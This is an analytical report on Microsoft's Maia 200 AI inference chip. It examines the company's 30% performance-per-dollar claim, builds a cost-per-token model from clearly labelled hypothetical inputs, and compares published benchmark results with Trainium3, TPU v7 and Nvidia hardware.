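Real software also falls short of peak memory bandwidth, so even the 1.43 ratio may be hard to achieve. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed Qwen 2.5 7B serving one request at a time on several Nvidia GPUs, and the high-end H100 used the smallest share of its bandwidth. In one configuration, a step took 17 milliseconds on the H100 and 63 on the much cheaper L4. If the weights were in 16 bits, they took up about 15 GB, which the H100 could in theory read in less than 5 milliseconds and the L4 in about 50. This is probably because fixed delays between operations take up a larger share of each step when the memory is faster. The same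 effect could reduce Maia 200's advantage over Trainium3 when serving one user at a time.

Software quality can outweigh these hardware ratios. Ding and colleagues compared training frameworks (the software that runs a model during training) on identical hardware. Even with the best settings they found for each, one framework took up to three times as long as another. If inference software varies as much, the variation could hide Maia 200's 1.43-fold bandwidth advantage over Trainium3 or make that advantage look twice as large.

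## What is the 30% better performance per dollar measured against?

In its launch posts, Microsoft compares Maia 200 with "the latest generation hardware in our fleet today" but doesn't name that hardware. It is most likely Nvidia's GB300, the newest GPU system Microsoft is known to have installed before the launch. The size of the claim is also unclear, because Microsoft has applied the 30% to performance per dollar, total cost of ownership and tokens per dollar.

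### How the wording changed

Guthrie used the same words on launch day, as did Dighe and Levin. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then repeated the claim on earnings calls in January, April and July 2026, according to Microsoft's transcripts.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Size and measure | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Guthrie; Dighe and Levin | "30% better performance per dollar" | "the latest generation hardware in our fleet today" |
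| 28 January | Nadella | "over 30% improved TCO" | "the latest generation hardware in our fleet" |
| 29 April | Nadella | "over 30% improved tokens per dollar" | "the latest silicon in our fleet" |
| 29 July | Nadella | "30% better performance per dollar" | "the latest-generation hardware in our fleet" |

Total cost of ownership (TCO) is everything an operator spends on hardware over its life, including the purchase, power, cooling, space and repairs. The other two measures instead divide output by cost.

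The April version is the most specific because it defines the output as tokens. It still leaves out the model, the response speed and whether the count includes prompt tokens, which cost much less than generated ones.

"Performance" could also mean FP4 arithmetic rather than tokens. Dighe and Levin rank Maia 200 among the best accelerators in any cloud for FP4 per dollar, which appears to be peak arithmetic divided by cost. Two days later, Nadella gave the chip's 10 petaFLOPS of FP4 and its improved TCO in the same sentence. When an analyst asked him about the chip's performance on that call, he pointed to GPT-5.2 and to what the transcript prints as "gems at SP4". He almost certainly said "GEMMs at FP4", where GEMM is the usual abbreviation for a matrix multiplication. If the 30% began as a figure for FP4 arithmetic per dollar, a service that spends most of its time waiting for memory would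 not get that improvement.

Nadella also has a broader goal for the fleet, "tokens per watt per dollar", which counts power twice because the dollars already include the electricity bill. A chip that uses little power would therefore compare better with other chips on this measure than on tokens per dollar.

### Which hardware is the baseline?

Several news outlets took the baseline to be Microsoft's previous chip. SiliconANGLE reported a 30% improvement over the original Maia. *Microsoft Rolls Out Next Inference Accelerator to Boost AI in Azure* (Benson, 2026, All About Circuits) describes the baseline as "prior-generation AI silicon", and *Microsoft debuts Maia 200, its most powerful and efficient AI chip* (Chambers) refers to "previous models".

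The 30% figure compares Maia 200 with "the latest generation hardware" in Microsoft's fleet, which can hardly mean Maia 100, a chip announced in 2023. Microsoft had deployed the first large-scale cluster of newer GB300s by October 2025, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. On the January call, Nadella described a fleet of Nvidia, AMD and Maia chips just before he gave the 30% figure.

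Dighe and Levin give further evidence against the Maia 100 reading when they write that Maia 200 has the best performance per dollar "of any inference system deployed in Azure". Azure runs a great deal of inference on GPUs, so the statement has a basis only if Microsoft compared Maia 200 with them in some way.

According to the headline of ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator*, Microsoft claimed better performance per dollar than Amazon and Google, but the article gives no such figure. It reports the FP4 and FP8 comparisons with the two companies' chips, and the headline probably combines those with the separate claim about cost. Nothing in the launch posts suggests that Microsoft has Trainium3 or TPU v7 in its fleet.

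In a promotional video, however, Guthrie called Maia "30 percent cheaper than any other AI silicon on the market today", according to a passage from The Register in Briefly's *Microsoft looks to drive down AI infra costs with Maia 200*. Taken literally, this much broader claim covers every AI chip from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google.

It is hard to see how Microsoft could know that. It knows what it pays Nvidia and AMD, but Amazon's and Google's own costs are not public. It could look up what Amazon and Google charge to rent their chips, but a rental price includes the owner's profit, so comparing it with Microsoft's internal cost would favour Maia. Guthrie also didn't say whether he meant the price of a chip or the cost of a token. Briefly's summary gives the claim as "30% lower silicon cost", which assumes the first meaning. The written posts are worded more carefully, and Guthrie most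 likely gave a loose version of the same figure on camera.

Other coverage stayed closer to Microsoft's text. Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces its Maia 200 AI Accelerator for Datacenters* repeated the baseline almost word for word, and HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 AI Accelerators To Boost Cloud AI Independence* described running models faster and more cheaply than "what's in Azure today". Analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) compared Maia 200 with GPUs and expected it to deliver much of their performance at a lower cost.

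On a call in January, Mark Murphy, an analyst at J.P. Morgan, called Maia 200's performance remarkable next to TPUs, Trainium and Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB300. Nadella accepted the compliment but didn't say which of them Microsoft had measured. He said that Microsoft would keep working with Nvidia and AMD so that its fleet would always have "access to the best TCO". Murphy had also asked Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, whether Maia would affect the gross margin on inference, but the call moved on to the next analyst before she answered.

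The idea that the baseline is the GB300 is therefore an inference from what Microsoft owned at the time. The baseline could also be an AMD system, or an average over everything Microsoft bought in 2025. The same Maia chip would have a different lead over each, because a 30% lead is easier to achieve over a system that is expensive for its performance than over the best value in the fleet.

### How large is a 30% improvement?

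A 30% rise in output per dollar is a smaller improvement than a 30% fall in cost. Suppose the baseline hardware generates a batch of tokens for $100. If Maia 200 generates 30% more tokens per dollar, the same batch costs $100 ÷ 1.3, or $76.92, whereas a 30% fall in cost would bring it down to $70.

| Meaning of "30%" | Cost of tokens that cost $100 on the baseline | Reduction in cost | Tokens per dollar |
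|---|---|---|---|
| 30% more tokens per dollar | $76.92 | 23% | 1.30 times the baseline |
| 30% lower TCO for the same tokens | $70.00 | 30% | 1.43 times the baseline |

On work that would cost $1 billion on the baseline hardware, the difference between the two is $69 million.

Nadella's January version, "over 30% improved TCO", fits the second row best if he meant it literally. He may have used "TCO" loosely to mean value for money, in which case his claim is the same as Guthrie's.

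Both versions can also be true if the TCO figure is per chip rather than per token. Suppose a Maia 200 costs 30% less to own than the baseline chip and generates 9% fewer tokens. Its output per dollar is then 0.91 ÷ 0.70, or 1.30 times the baseline. This would match the expectation at Directions on Microsoft of somewhat less performance for a lot less money, but Microsoft has not published the per-chip cost and token figures needed to confirm it.

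### What goes into the cost of a token

The cost of a token is what an accelerator costs per year divided by the number of tokens it generates per year:

cost per token = (*P* ÷ *L* + *E* + *O*) ÷ (*S* × *U* × 31,536,000)

- *P* is the purchase price, including the accelerator's share of the server, network and rack.
- *L* is the lifetime in years.
- *E* is the yearly cost of electricity, including cooling.
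- *O* is the yearly cost of everything else, such as the building, staff and repairs.
- *S* is the speed in tokens per second when the accelerator is busy.
- *U* is utilisation, the share of that speed it averages over the year.

The last number is the number of seconds in a year. The formula leaves out the cost of borrowing money to buy the hardware. Including it would make expensive hardware look somewhat worse.

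The following inputs are invented for a hypothetical accelerator. It costs $45,000, and its share of the server, network and rack costs another $15,000, so *P* is $60,000. It lasts six years, the period over which Microsoft depreciates its servers. It draws an average of 1.5 kW, including cooling, which costs $1,051 a year at $0.08 per kWh. Other costs are $3,000 a year. It generates 5,000 tokens per second when busy, and its utilisation is 50%.

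The yearly cost is $10,000 + $1,051 + $3,000, or $14,051. The accelerator generates 78.8 billion tokens a year, so a million tokens cost about 17.8 cents. The table shows what happens if one input improves by 30% and the others stay the same:

| Change | Cost per year | Cost per million tokens | Change in tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $14,051 | 17.8 cents | |
| Purchase price falls to $42,000 | $11,051 | 14.0 cents | +27% |
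| Lifetime rises to 7.8 years | $11,744 | 14.9 cents | +20% |
| Power falls to 1.05 kW | $13,736 | 17.4 cents | +2% |
| Other costs fall to $2,100 | $13,151 | 16.7 cents | +7% |
| Speed rises to 6,500 tokens per second | $14,051 | 13.7 cents | +30% |
| Utilisation rises to 65% | $14,051 | 13.7 cents | +30% |

Only improvements in speed and utilisation raise tokens per dollar by the same percentage, because they increase the output from every dollar the operator spends. A lower purchase price helps almost as much here, because the purchase is 71% of the yearly cost. If "30% cheaper" applied only to the $45,000 accelerator, as in Briefly's summary of Guthrie's claim, tokens per dollar would rise by just 19%.

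Power matters less as a cost than the attention it gets suggests, but it matters more when a company can't get enough of it. According to HotHardware, Nadella had complained of chips "sitting in inventory" because Microsoft lacked the power to run them. A chip in storage loses value and produces nothing. An operator short of power can run more chips if each draws less, and the extra tokens may be worth much more than the electricity saved.

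Some of these costs also depend on accounting. In July, Hood announced that Microsoft would spread the cost of its data centres over 25 years instead of 15. If $1,500 of the example's $3,000 in other costs were for the building, the change would cut that to $900 a year and raise tokens per dollar by about 4%, with no change to the machines. It would barely affect Maia's lead, because it applies whichever chips are in the buildings, but it shows why a TCO figure needs a published method.

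### The supplier's margin

When Microsoft buys an Nvidia GPU, it pays for the manufacturing, a share of the design work and Nvidia's profit. It avoids that profit when it has its own chip made. On the April call, Hood gave this as one of the purposes of Microsoft's in-house hardware, speaking of being able to "take margins out of the infra stack".

The effect can be large enough to explain the whole 30%. Suppose the supplier spends $13,500 making the $45,000 accelerator in the example and keeps the other 70% of the price to cover development, overheads and profit. A cloud company that could have an identical chip made for $13,500 would pay $28,500 for the complete system instead of $60,000. Its yearly cost would fall from $14,051 to $8,801, and it would get 60% more tokens per dollar with no change in speed or power use.

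The company would still get 30% more tokens per dollar even if its own chip were 19% slower than the supplier's.

A 30% lead over Nvidia's hardware would therefore show that Maia 200 is cheaper for Microsoft to use at the prices it pays, not that the chip is better engineered. Microsoft needs to know this when it decides what to install, but a company that had to buy both chips at a normal commercial markup might find the GPU cheaper.

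Real savings are also smaller than the example suggests, because Microsoft still pays a profit margin to TSMC, which makes the processor, and to the companies that make the memory. But Microsoft may save on the rest of the system. Dighe and Levin write that Maia's built-in network controller replaces separate network cards, that the direct links within a tray reduce the need for switches, and that the switches are standard Ethernet models available from several vendors.

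Two more inputs could easily favour the GPU, and one is how long each chip stays useful. Maia 200 is built for inference with low-precision number formats, while Microsoft can move an older GPU to training or rent it to a customer who needs BF16. If the slower in-house chip in the example became obsolete after four years while the GPU lasted six, the in-house chip's 30% lead would shrink to 2%. Nadella says that Microsoft's software keeps the latest models running on ageing hardware, which could help Maia too. But nobody yet knows how well a 2026 inference chip will suit the models of 2031.

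The other is utilisation. If the in-house chip averaged 40% because it can run fewer kinds of work, and the GPU averaged 50%, the lead would fall to 4%. Guthrie, however, writes that designing the chip, software and data centre together leads to higher utilisation, though he gives no figure.

Microsoft may not pass any of the savings on to customers. Directions on Microsoft expects Maia 200 to lower costs for organisations that run their own models. But demand for Azure has exceeded Microsoft's supply all year, so it has little reason to cut prices. Revenue per token on Foundry rose in the quarter to September, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October earnings call.

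The 30% can't be confirmed from Microsoft's accounts either. The gross margin of its cloud business went from 67% in the last quarter of 2025 to 66%, 65% and 66% in the next three. Hood attributed the year-on-year declines mainly to investment in AI and to Azure's growing share of sales. Maia could have saved a good deal of money, but its effect can't be isolated in these figures because Microsoft doesn't report how many of the chips it has or how much work they do.

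### The cost of developing the chip

Designing a chip costs the same whether the company makes a thousand or a million. If *D* is the total development cost and *N* is the number of chips, each chip's share is *D* ÷ *N*, which can be added to the purchase price in the formula.

Suppose the slower in-house chip cost $2 billion to develop, another invented figure. Its lead over the GPU then depends on how many the company installs:

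| Chips installed | Development cost per chip | Tokens per dollar compared with the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost not counted | $0 | +30% |
| 1,000,000 | $2,000 | +25% |
| 200,000 | $10,000 | +9% |
| 100,000 | $20,000 | −6% |

The company would break even at about 126,000 chips.

Microsoft doesn't say whether the 30% figure accounts for the cost of developing Maia 200. Neither launch post mentions that cost, and Nadella didn't mention it when he gave the figure on the calls. The figure probably excludes it, because companies generally record chip design as a research expense in the year they do the work, separately from the cost of hardware. A TCO calculated from hardware and operating costs would therefore leave it out. But the GPU's price already includes a contribution to Nvidia's research.

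Leaving out the design cost is reasonable when choosing between another rack of Maia and another rack of GPUs, because Microsoft has already spent that money. The cost does belong in any judgement of whether designing Maia was worth it. It also recurs with each generation. Nadella said in January that chip design is "not a one-generation game" and that a company has to be "ahead for all time to come". Microsoft will have to pay to design Maia 300 and its successors, and each will need enough volume to justify its own design cost.

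Software adds to the development cost. Microsoft's engineers have to write and tune code for each model they move to Maia, whereas most models already run on Nvidia's GPUs. As with the chip design, this work costs less per token the more Microsoft uses the code.

### Why did the figure stay at 30%?

Microsoft gave the same figure in January, April and July, and over that period it reported large gains in the output of its existing hardware. The table lists these gains, along with the calls before and after them for comparison. Throughput here means the amount of work a system completes in a given time.

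| Earnings call | Reported gain in throughput | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 30% per GPU | GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 |
| January 2026 | 50% | OpenAI models behind Microsoft's Copilots |
| April 2026 | 40% | the most-used models across Copilot |
| July 2026 | fourfold "since the start of the year" | Copilot |
| October 2026 | more than 50% in one quarter | Copilot |

The July figure probably covers Microsoft's financial year, which begins in July, so it includes the three gains before it. If those were quarterly gains in roughly the same workload, they multiply to 1.3 × 1.5 × 1.4, or 2.7 times. Another gain of 47% in the quarter to June, in line with the other quarters, would bring the total to four times. If Nadella meant the calendar year, throughput would have had to almost triple between April and July.

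Gains like these should change a comparison between two kinds of hardware unless both improve at the same rate. If the baseline GPUs became 40% faster after January and Maia 200 didn't improve, Maia's 30% lead would become a 7% deficit. If the GPUs became four times as fast, Maia would deliver about a third as many tokens per dollar as the GPUs.

Both may have improved together. Some of the best ways to raise throughput, such as reusing the KV cache for repeated prompts or grouping requests more efficiently, work on any chip. Microsoft has also moved work to its own smaller models. Nadella said in July that this had reduced GPU costs by up to 84% for images in PowerPoint and by 89% for voice in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business software. Smaller models would also be cheaper to run on Maia.

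But the two probably didn't improve at exactly the same rate. Software for a new chip usually improves quickly in the first months, because engineers have had less time to find its bottlenecks, so if anything Maia's lead should have grown. By July, Maia's workload had also changed to include Microsoft's MAI models as well as OpenAI's, and Nadella claimed a separate 40% gain in performance per watt for the MAI models.

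Hardware prices also rose. Hood said in April that more expensive components would add about $25 billion to Microsoft's capital spending in 2026, out of roughly $190 billion. Such increases can raise the price of an in-house chip by a larger percentage than that of a GPU, because components make up more of its price. If the memory for each chip in the earlier example cost $3,000 more, and the supplier passed on exactly that amount, the in-house chip's lead would fall from 30% to 27%.

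The simplest explanation is that Microsoft calculated the figure once around the time of the launch and Nadella kept repeating it. The July wording supports this because it goes back almost exactly to Guthrie's sentence. The "over" in January and April could also mean that the number was higher and Microsoft chose not to publish it, but a company with a growing lead would normally want to say so.

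The figure may also be independent of software. If Microsoft divided peak arithmetic performance by TCO, the result would stay the same however much the fleet's throughput improved. The 30% would then measure computing capacity per dollar and would be only a rough guide to the cost of a token.

### Newer Nvidia hardware

Microsoft's claim compares Maia 200 with the newest hardware in its fleet, so the baseline should change when newer hardware arrives. The baseline may not have changed between January and July, since in July Nadella still described Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin and AMD's Helios system as hardware Microsoft was going to deploy.

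AlphaSense reports that Microsoft had "docked" its first Vera Rubin GPUs by the October call, which was held on the 28th (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Docking means that the hardware has reached the data centre, but it can be some time before it runs customers' work. Microsoft was also still installing GB300s, and had cut the time from delivery to operation by about 20% in a quarter. AlphaSense mentions Maia only as part of the fleet, alongside Nvidia's and AMD's hardware, and gives no figure for its performance per dollar. The missing figure is weak evidence that Microsoft has dropped the claim, because a summary can easily omit it.

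If the 30% was measured against the GB300, Vera Rubin would need to deliver 30% more tokens per dollar than the GB300 to match Maia 200. That is a modest improvement for a new generation, though whether Vera Rubin achieves it depends on what Nvidia charges. Vera Rubin beat Trainium3 in the SemiAnalysis benchmark of coding agents, so Nvidia's margin evidently doesn't prevent its newest hardware from competing on cost with a cloud company's own chip.

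## What measurements of Maia 200 have been published?

By early December 2026, only Microsoft had published measurements of Maia 200. Its engineers timed single operations and one small language model, and the company gave efficiency ratios without describing the tests. InferenceX, an outside benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, had included Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 but not Maia 200.

Microsoft's results for the chip are:

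| Date in 2026 | Result | Workload | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 40% better performance per watt | MAI models | not stated |
| August | up to 99.69% of peak in BF16 and 96% in FP8 | 6,143 matrix multiplications on one chip | the chip's own peak at 2 GHz |
| August | 94% of link bandwidth | gathering data across eight chips | the links' own limit |
| August | almost 1.3 TB/s and 655 GB/s | two other kinds of exchange between chips | nothing |
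| August | 1,650 TFLOPS | attention | nothing |
| August | 2,434 tokens per second | Qwen 2.5 7B | an estimated maximum |
| August | 30% lower cost and 15% less energy | not stated | any other accelerator in Microsoft's fleet |

Microsoft did not compare any of these results with a Trainium or a TPU.

### The 40% gain in performance per watt

On the July earnings call, Nadella said that Microsoft was designing its MAI models together with its chips and was "seeing 40% better performance per watt when running MAI models on Maia 200". Microsoft's transcript of his remarks gives no baseline. He could have meant any of these:

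- MAI models use less energy on Maia 200 than on GPUs. The 40% would then mostly measure the chip.
- MAI models use less energy on Maia 200 than other models do, such as OpenAI's. The 40% would then mostly measure the models.
- MAI models use less energy on Maia 200 than they did before Microsoft tuned them for it. The 40% would then measure the tuning.

The first reading is the most natural, because Nadella had compared Maia 200 with the rest of the fleet a few minutes earlier. But he gave the 40% figure in a sentence about designing models and chips together, which fits the other two readings just as well.

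A month later, Xu and colleagues wrote that "internal data" suggested a smaller energy saving, 15% over any other AI accelerator in Microsoft's fleet, and repeated the 30% figure for cost. A 15% saving means 18% more work from the same energy, whereas 40% better performance per watt would be a 29% saving.

Both figures could be right. MAI models may suit Maia 200 unusually well, and the 15% may be an average over many models. The baselines may also differ, since the 15% is relative to the most efficient alternative in the fleet and the 40% could be relative to older hardware. Neither figure comes with a response speed or specifies whether the power includes host processors, switches and cooling.

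### Matrix multiplication

The matrix tests in the August paper are the best-documented results. For each matrix size, the chip repeatedly loaded both matrices from HBM, multiplied them and wrote the result back until the total time passed one millisecond, so the timings include memory traffic. The BF16 tests ranged from 85 to 5,000 operations per byte, on both sides of the chip's balance point of 169.

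The best BF16 result is about 1,176 TFLOPS, or 93% of the peak that Microsoft advertises. The best FP8 result is about 4,530 TFLOPS, or 89%, though it rises to 4,594 if calculated from the FP8 peak that Xu and colleagues print for their test system, which is slightly higher than its clock speed implies. Both FP8 figures are just below the 4,614 TFLOPS that Google lists for TPU v7. Maia 200's advertised FP8 peak is 10% higher than the TPU's, but a lower clock and a small loss of efficiency are enough to cancel that lead. A real TPU would also fall short of its specification, so these results don't show that Maia 200 is slower.

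Xu and colleagues also report that the chip exceeded 90% of its BF16 peak in every multiplication above 58 trillion operations. They probably meant 58 billion, because multiplying two square matrices in 58 trillion operations would have an intensity of about 10,000 operations per byte, twice the highest they tested. A square multiplication with 58 billion operations uses matrices with 3,072 rows and has an intensity of 1,024, well within the tested range. If 58 billion is right, the largest layers of Qwen 2.5 7B would reach the threshold with a prompt of about 430 tokens, so a lot of prefill work could run close to the peak.

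Microsoft's most prominent claim is about FP4, but the paper has no FP4 timings. The FP8 results make it likely that large enough FP4 multiplications also run efficiently. But FP4's balance point is twice that of FP8, so a multiplication has to do twice as much work per byte before it can use the full rate.

Xu and colleagues report that each Maia 200 tile's matrix unit has a BF16 mode, which runs at an eighth of the unit's FP4 rate. NAND Research had attributed the chip's BF16 peak to its vector units, but all the vector processors together could supply less than a tenth of that peak. BF16 multiplications are still slow, but they leave the vector processors free for steps such as softmax.

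Xu and colleagues write that their results beat those of comparable GPUs and CPUs, but that they "consciously refrain from a direct comparison". They don't name the other chips or give their timings, so readers can't check the claim.

### Links between chips

Xu and colleagues also tested an all-gather, an operation in which every chip collects the data held by all the others. For large messages, eight chips on two trays reached 94% of the bandwidth limit. For small messages, where delay matters more, they reached 78% of the limit set by a delay of 4 microseconds.

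At the Hot Chips conference the same month, Microsoft showed results for two other exchanges, ServeTheHome reported. One was an all-reduce, in which the chips add up their partial results and each receives the total. Splitting every layer of a model across several chips requires this exchange, which ran at almost 1.3 TB per second, more than 90% of Maia 200's one-way link bandwidth.

In an all-to-all, each chip sends different data to every other chip, as when a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens to their experts. All-to-all throughput peaked at 655 GB per second, less than half the link bandwidth.

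The layout of the links could explain the lower speed. If Microsoft again used eight chips on two trays, each chip would send four-sevenths of its data to the other tray, through switched links that carry 0.4 TB per second. That would limit the whole exchange to 0.7 TB per second, and the measured 655 GB per second would be 94% of that. An all-gather avoids this limit because each piece of data can cross to the other tray once and be copied there over the faster direct links. ServeTheHome doesn't give the number of chips, so the match may be a coincidence. Either way, Maia 200's total link bandwidth overstates how fast it can exchange data between experts.

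### The Qwen 2.5 7B result

Only one published result gives the speed of a whole language model on Maia 200. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen 2.5 7B using PyTorch and standard operations, with little special tuning. They report that it generated 2,434 tokens per second after 16,384 tokens of earlier text, more than 70% of the speed they estimate to be possible.

The reported speed is more than five times what one chip could reach on a single request. For each token, the chip has to read 14.14 GB of weights and 0.94 GB of KV cache. At 7 TB per second this takes 2.15 milliseconds, which limits the chip to about 464 tokens per second.

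A shorter number format can't explain the difference, because even if every weight and cache entry were stored in 4 bits, the limit would be about 1,860 tokens per second. The SRAM can't explain it either, because it has room for less than 2% of the 16-bit weights.

The chip may have served several requests at once. With 13 requests, each with its own cache, the limit would be about 3,450 tokens per second, and the reported 2,434 would be just over 70% of it. Or several chips may have shared the model. Eight chips would have a limit of about 3,700 tokens per second, but 2,434 is only 66% of that. However, Xu and colleagues describe a single sequence on a single chip. Until Microsoft explains the setup, the figure shouldn't be compared with results from other chips.

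Qwen 2.5 7B is also unrepresentative of the work Microsoft built the chip for. Xu and colleagues say the main demand is for frontier models with trillions of weights. These models use a mixture of experts and run across many chips, with constant traffic between trays. Microsoft has published no tokens-per-second figure for serving one.

### What Maia 300 reveals about Maia 200

Microsoft announced Maia 200's successor, Maia 300, on 12 October 2026, and Borkar and Dighe (2026) presented it to developers in *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture*. Microsoft claims that a rack of Maia 300s will generate up to seven times as many tokens as a rack of Maia 200s. The new rack has twice as many chips, so the claimed gain per chip is up to 3.5 times. Microsoft also claims 2.5 times the performance per watt.

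If both ratios are for the same workload, each Maia 300 would use 1.4 times the Maia 200's 750 W, or about 1,050 W.

Microsoft must have a tokens-per-rack figure for Maia 200, from a test or a model, to calculate the ratio, but it published only the ratio. The Maia 300 figure is presumably a projection, since the chip doesn't go into production until 2027. "Up to" means that Microsoft chose the most favourable case, which may be one that Maia 200 handles badly. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026), Maia 300 can move KV caches between prefill and decode chips without leaving its Ethernet network. Long prompts might therefore show a larger gain than short ones.

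The October announcement also included a claim of 40% more tokens per megawatt than GPU systems. This is probably the figure Nadella gave in July, reworded and with the baseline now stated. If the 40% were for Maia 300, and Maia 300 is 2.5 times as efficient as Maia 200, then Maia 200 would produce only 56% as many tokens per megawatt as those GPUs. That would be hard to reconcile with the energy saving in the August paper, unless the GPUs were a newer generation.

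InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned the tokens-per-megawatt metric. A megawatt is a rate of energy use, so the metric only makes sense as tokens per second per megawatt. The number of tokens per second depends heavily on how long users are willing to wait, and the megawatt could cover the chips alone or the whole data centre.

"GPU systems" is also vague, and the choice of GPU could easily decide the result. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system improved throughput per watt more than tenfold over the previous generation on AI agent workloads. This is Nvidia's own figure for one kind of work, but even a much smaller improvement would eliminate a 40% lead over the older GPUs.

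### How a benchmark plots throughput against speed

An inference benchmark can avoid much of this vagueness by running the same model at many batch sizes and plotting every result. The horizontal axis shows tokens per second per user, and the vertical axis shows the system's total output, usually per chip, per watt or per dollar. The curve slopes down to the right because a larger batch raises total output but slows each user down. The chip with the higher curve at a given speed is better at that speed, and since two curves can cross, the better chip can depend on the speed.

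MLPerf Endpoints, a new test from the industry group MLCommons, shows how far apart two points on one curve can be. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives these results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72:

| | 5 requests at once | 1,536 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens per second | 804 | 48,929 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 161 | 32 |
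| Time within which 90% of requests got their first token | 0.2 seconds | 9.2 seconds |

The larger batch generates 61 times as many tokens, but an operator who promised that 90% of users would see a first token within four seconds couldn't use it. Nexithon Technologies recommends comparing systems by goodput divided by cost. Goodput counts only the output that meets such a target.

Maia 200 has no published curve of this kind. Coverage of the autumn MLPerf rounds focused on Nvidia and AMD hardware. The September round of MLPerf Inference, the older of the two tests, included its first Vera Rubin results and an AMD system with 512 MI355X chips (Schilling, 2026, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*).

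SemiAnalysis's InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX, covers more of the chips that cloud companies design for themselves. In early November, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) described it as the only inference benchmark in the world to include TPU v7, OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, Nvidia's Vera Rubin and AMD's GPUs, and said that Trainium2 and Trainium3 would follow. The paper named Microsoft Azure among the benchmark's supporters but didn't mention Maia.

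### How Trainium3 and TPU v7 did

In September, SemiAnalysis published its first results for TPU v7, which it tested by running Qwen3.5 397B in FP8 on single prompts. It found that TPU v7 delivered up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300, also in FP8. On all the systems, the same chips did both prefill and decoding.

Newer results come from AgentX, the part of InferenceX that replays real sessions of AI coding agents. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) introduced this open-source test in August in *AgentX*, with contexts of up to a million tokens. The first dataset came from 393 sessions shared by users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Faisal (2026) reports in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* that the median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens.

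A workload with these proportions mostly tests memory rather than prefill, because more than 95% of the input was already in the KV cache, according to Quilici and colleagues. At that rate, the chip would process only about 7,000 new tokens in the median request, but it would read the cache for all 142,000 at every decoding step.

The AgentX results for the two chips, in tokens per dollar, are:

| Chip | Model and format | Result |
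|---|---|---|
| TPU v7 | GLM-5.2, FP8 | 1.2 to 2.7 times Nvidia's B200 and B300 and AMD's MI355X, at 60 to 300 tokens per second for each user |
| TPU v7 | Qwen3.5, FP8 | ahead of Nvidia's GB300 in FP8 at every speed and level with it in FP4 |
| TPU v7 | Kimi K3, MXFP4 weights | 1.15 to 2.5 times the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X, and competitive with the GB300 |
| TPU v7 | Muse Spark Open, NVFP4 weights | competitive |
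| Trainium3 | GLM-5.2/5.3, FP4 | up to 2.28 times the GB300, B300 and MI355X |

Shan and colleagues report that TPU v7 does well here despite having no native FP4 arithmetic, but that Nvidia's GPUs still beat it on GLM-5.2 when they use FP4.

Trainium3's lead over Nvidia's GB300 depends on the response speed at which the two are compared. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) gives the lead as 4% in its headline and as up to 2.28 times in the line below, but does not explain how the two figures relate. They probably describe different response speeds.

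These tests are more independent than anything published about Maia 200, but the chip makers are still involved. Amazon submitted the Trainium3 results itself on 25 November, and they are a preview, according to Faisal. Google's engineers worked on the TPU software, and two software companies, RadixArk and Inferact, submitted the results for Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3. This involvement helps, because badly tuned software would make a chip look worse than it is. SemiAnalysis also publishes the setup, and competitors can respond. Nvidia did so after the first Qwen3.5 result, and Shan and colleagues report that TPU v7 in FP8 still delivered 1.64 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's first FP4 counter-submission over most of the curve.

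Comparisons with the GB300 can't reliably place Maia 200 in this ranking. If Maia 200 generates 30% more tokens per dollar than the GB300, and Trainium3 generates between 4% and 128% more, Maia 200 would fall within Trainium3's range. But Microsoft hasn't confirmed that the GB300 is its baseline. Its workload is unknown, and it presumably used its own costs, while SemiAnalysis estimates costs for every chip. Differences in the baseline, workload or costs could move Maia 200 to either end of the range or outside it.

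### Can outsiders test the chip?

Nobody outside Microsoft can easily add Maia 200 to such a benchmark. Microsoft's announcements offer customers models that run on the chip and don't mention renting the chip itself. In January, Microsoft said that Maia 200 would serve models including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and lower the cost of running Foundry and Microsoft 365 Copilot (Chowdhry, *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200, A New Inference Accelerator*, 2026). Microsoft's Superintelligence team, another early user, planned to generate synthetic training data with it, according to ITPro. The notes to a podcast from the same week, Semi Doped's *An Interview with Microsoft's Saurabh Dighe About Maia 200* (2026), mention "many internal customers".

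InfoQ reports that Microsoft plans to make the Maia family the main inference system for its own products and to deploy several gigawatts of the chips from 2027.

A customer can time the answers from a model that Microsoft serves on Maia 200, but this measures only the speed for one user, which is one axis of the benchmark plot. The customer can't see how many other requests share the chip, how many chips run the model or how much power they draw. Azure also runs models on Nvidia and AMD hardware, so the customer would need Microsoft to confirm which chip handled the request.

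Outsiders can use the simulator and cost calculator in the Maia 200 development kit, whose preview is open to developers, academics, open-source contributors and AI labs. The kit also supports PyTorch and the Triton programming language, according to All About Circuits. The simulator should let developers debug a program and compare the predicted speeds of two versions. The cost calculator could also show which assumptions most affect the cost of a token, if Microsoft lets users change them.

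The simulator may be fairly accurate for a single chip. Maia 200 has no hardware-managed caches, and software schedules most of the data movement in advance, so Xu and colleagues saw very little variation between repeated timings. A developer could simulate multiplying two 3,072-row matrices in BF16 and check whether the prediction is near 90% of the peak, as the published tests suggest.

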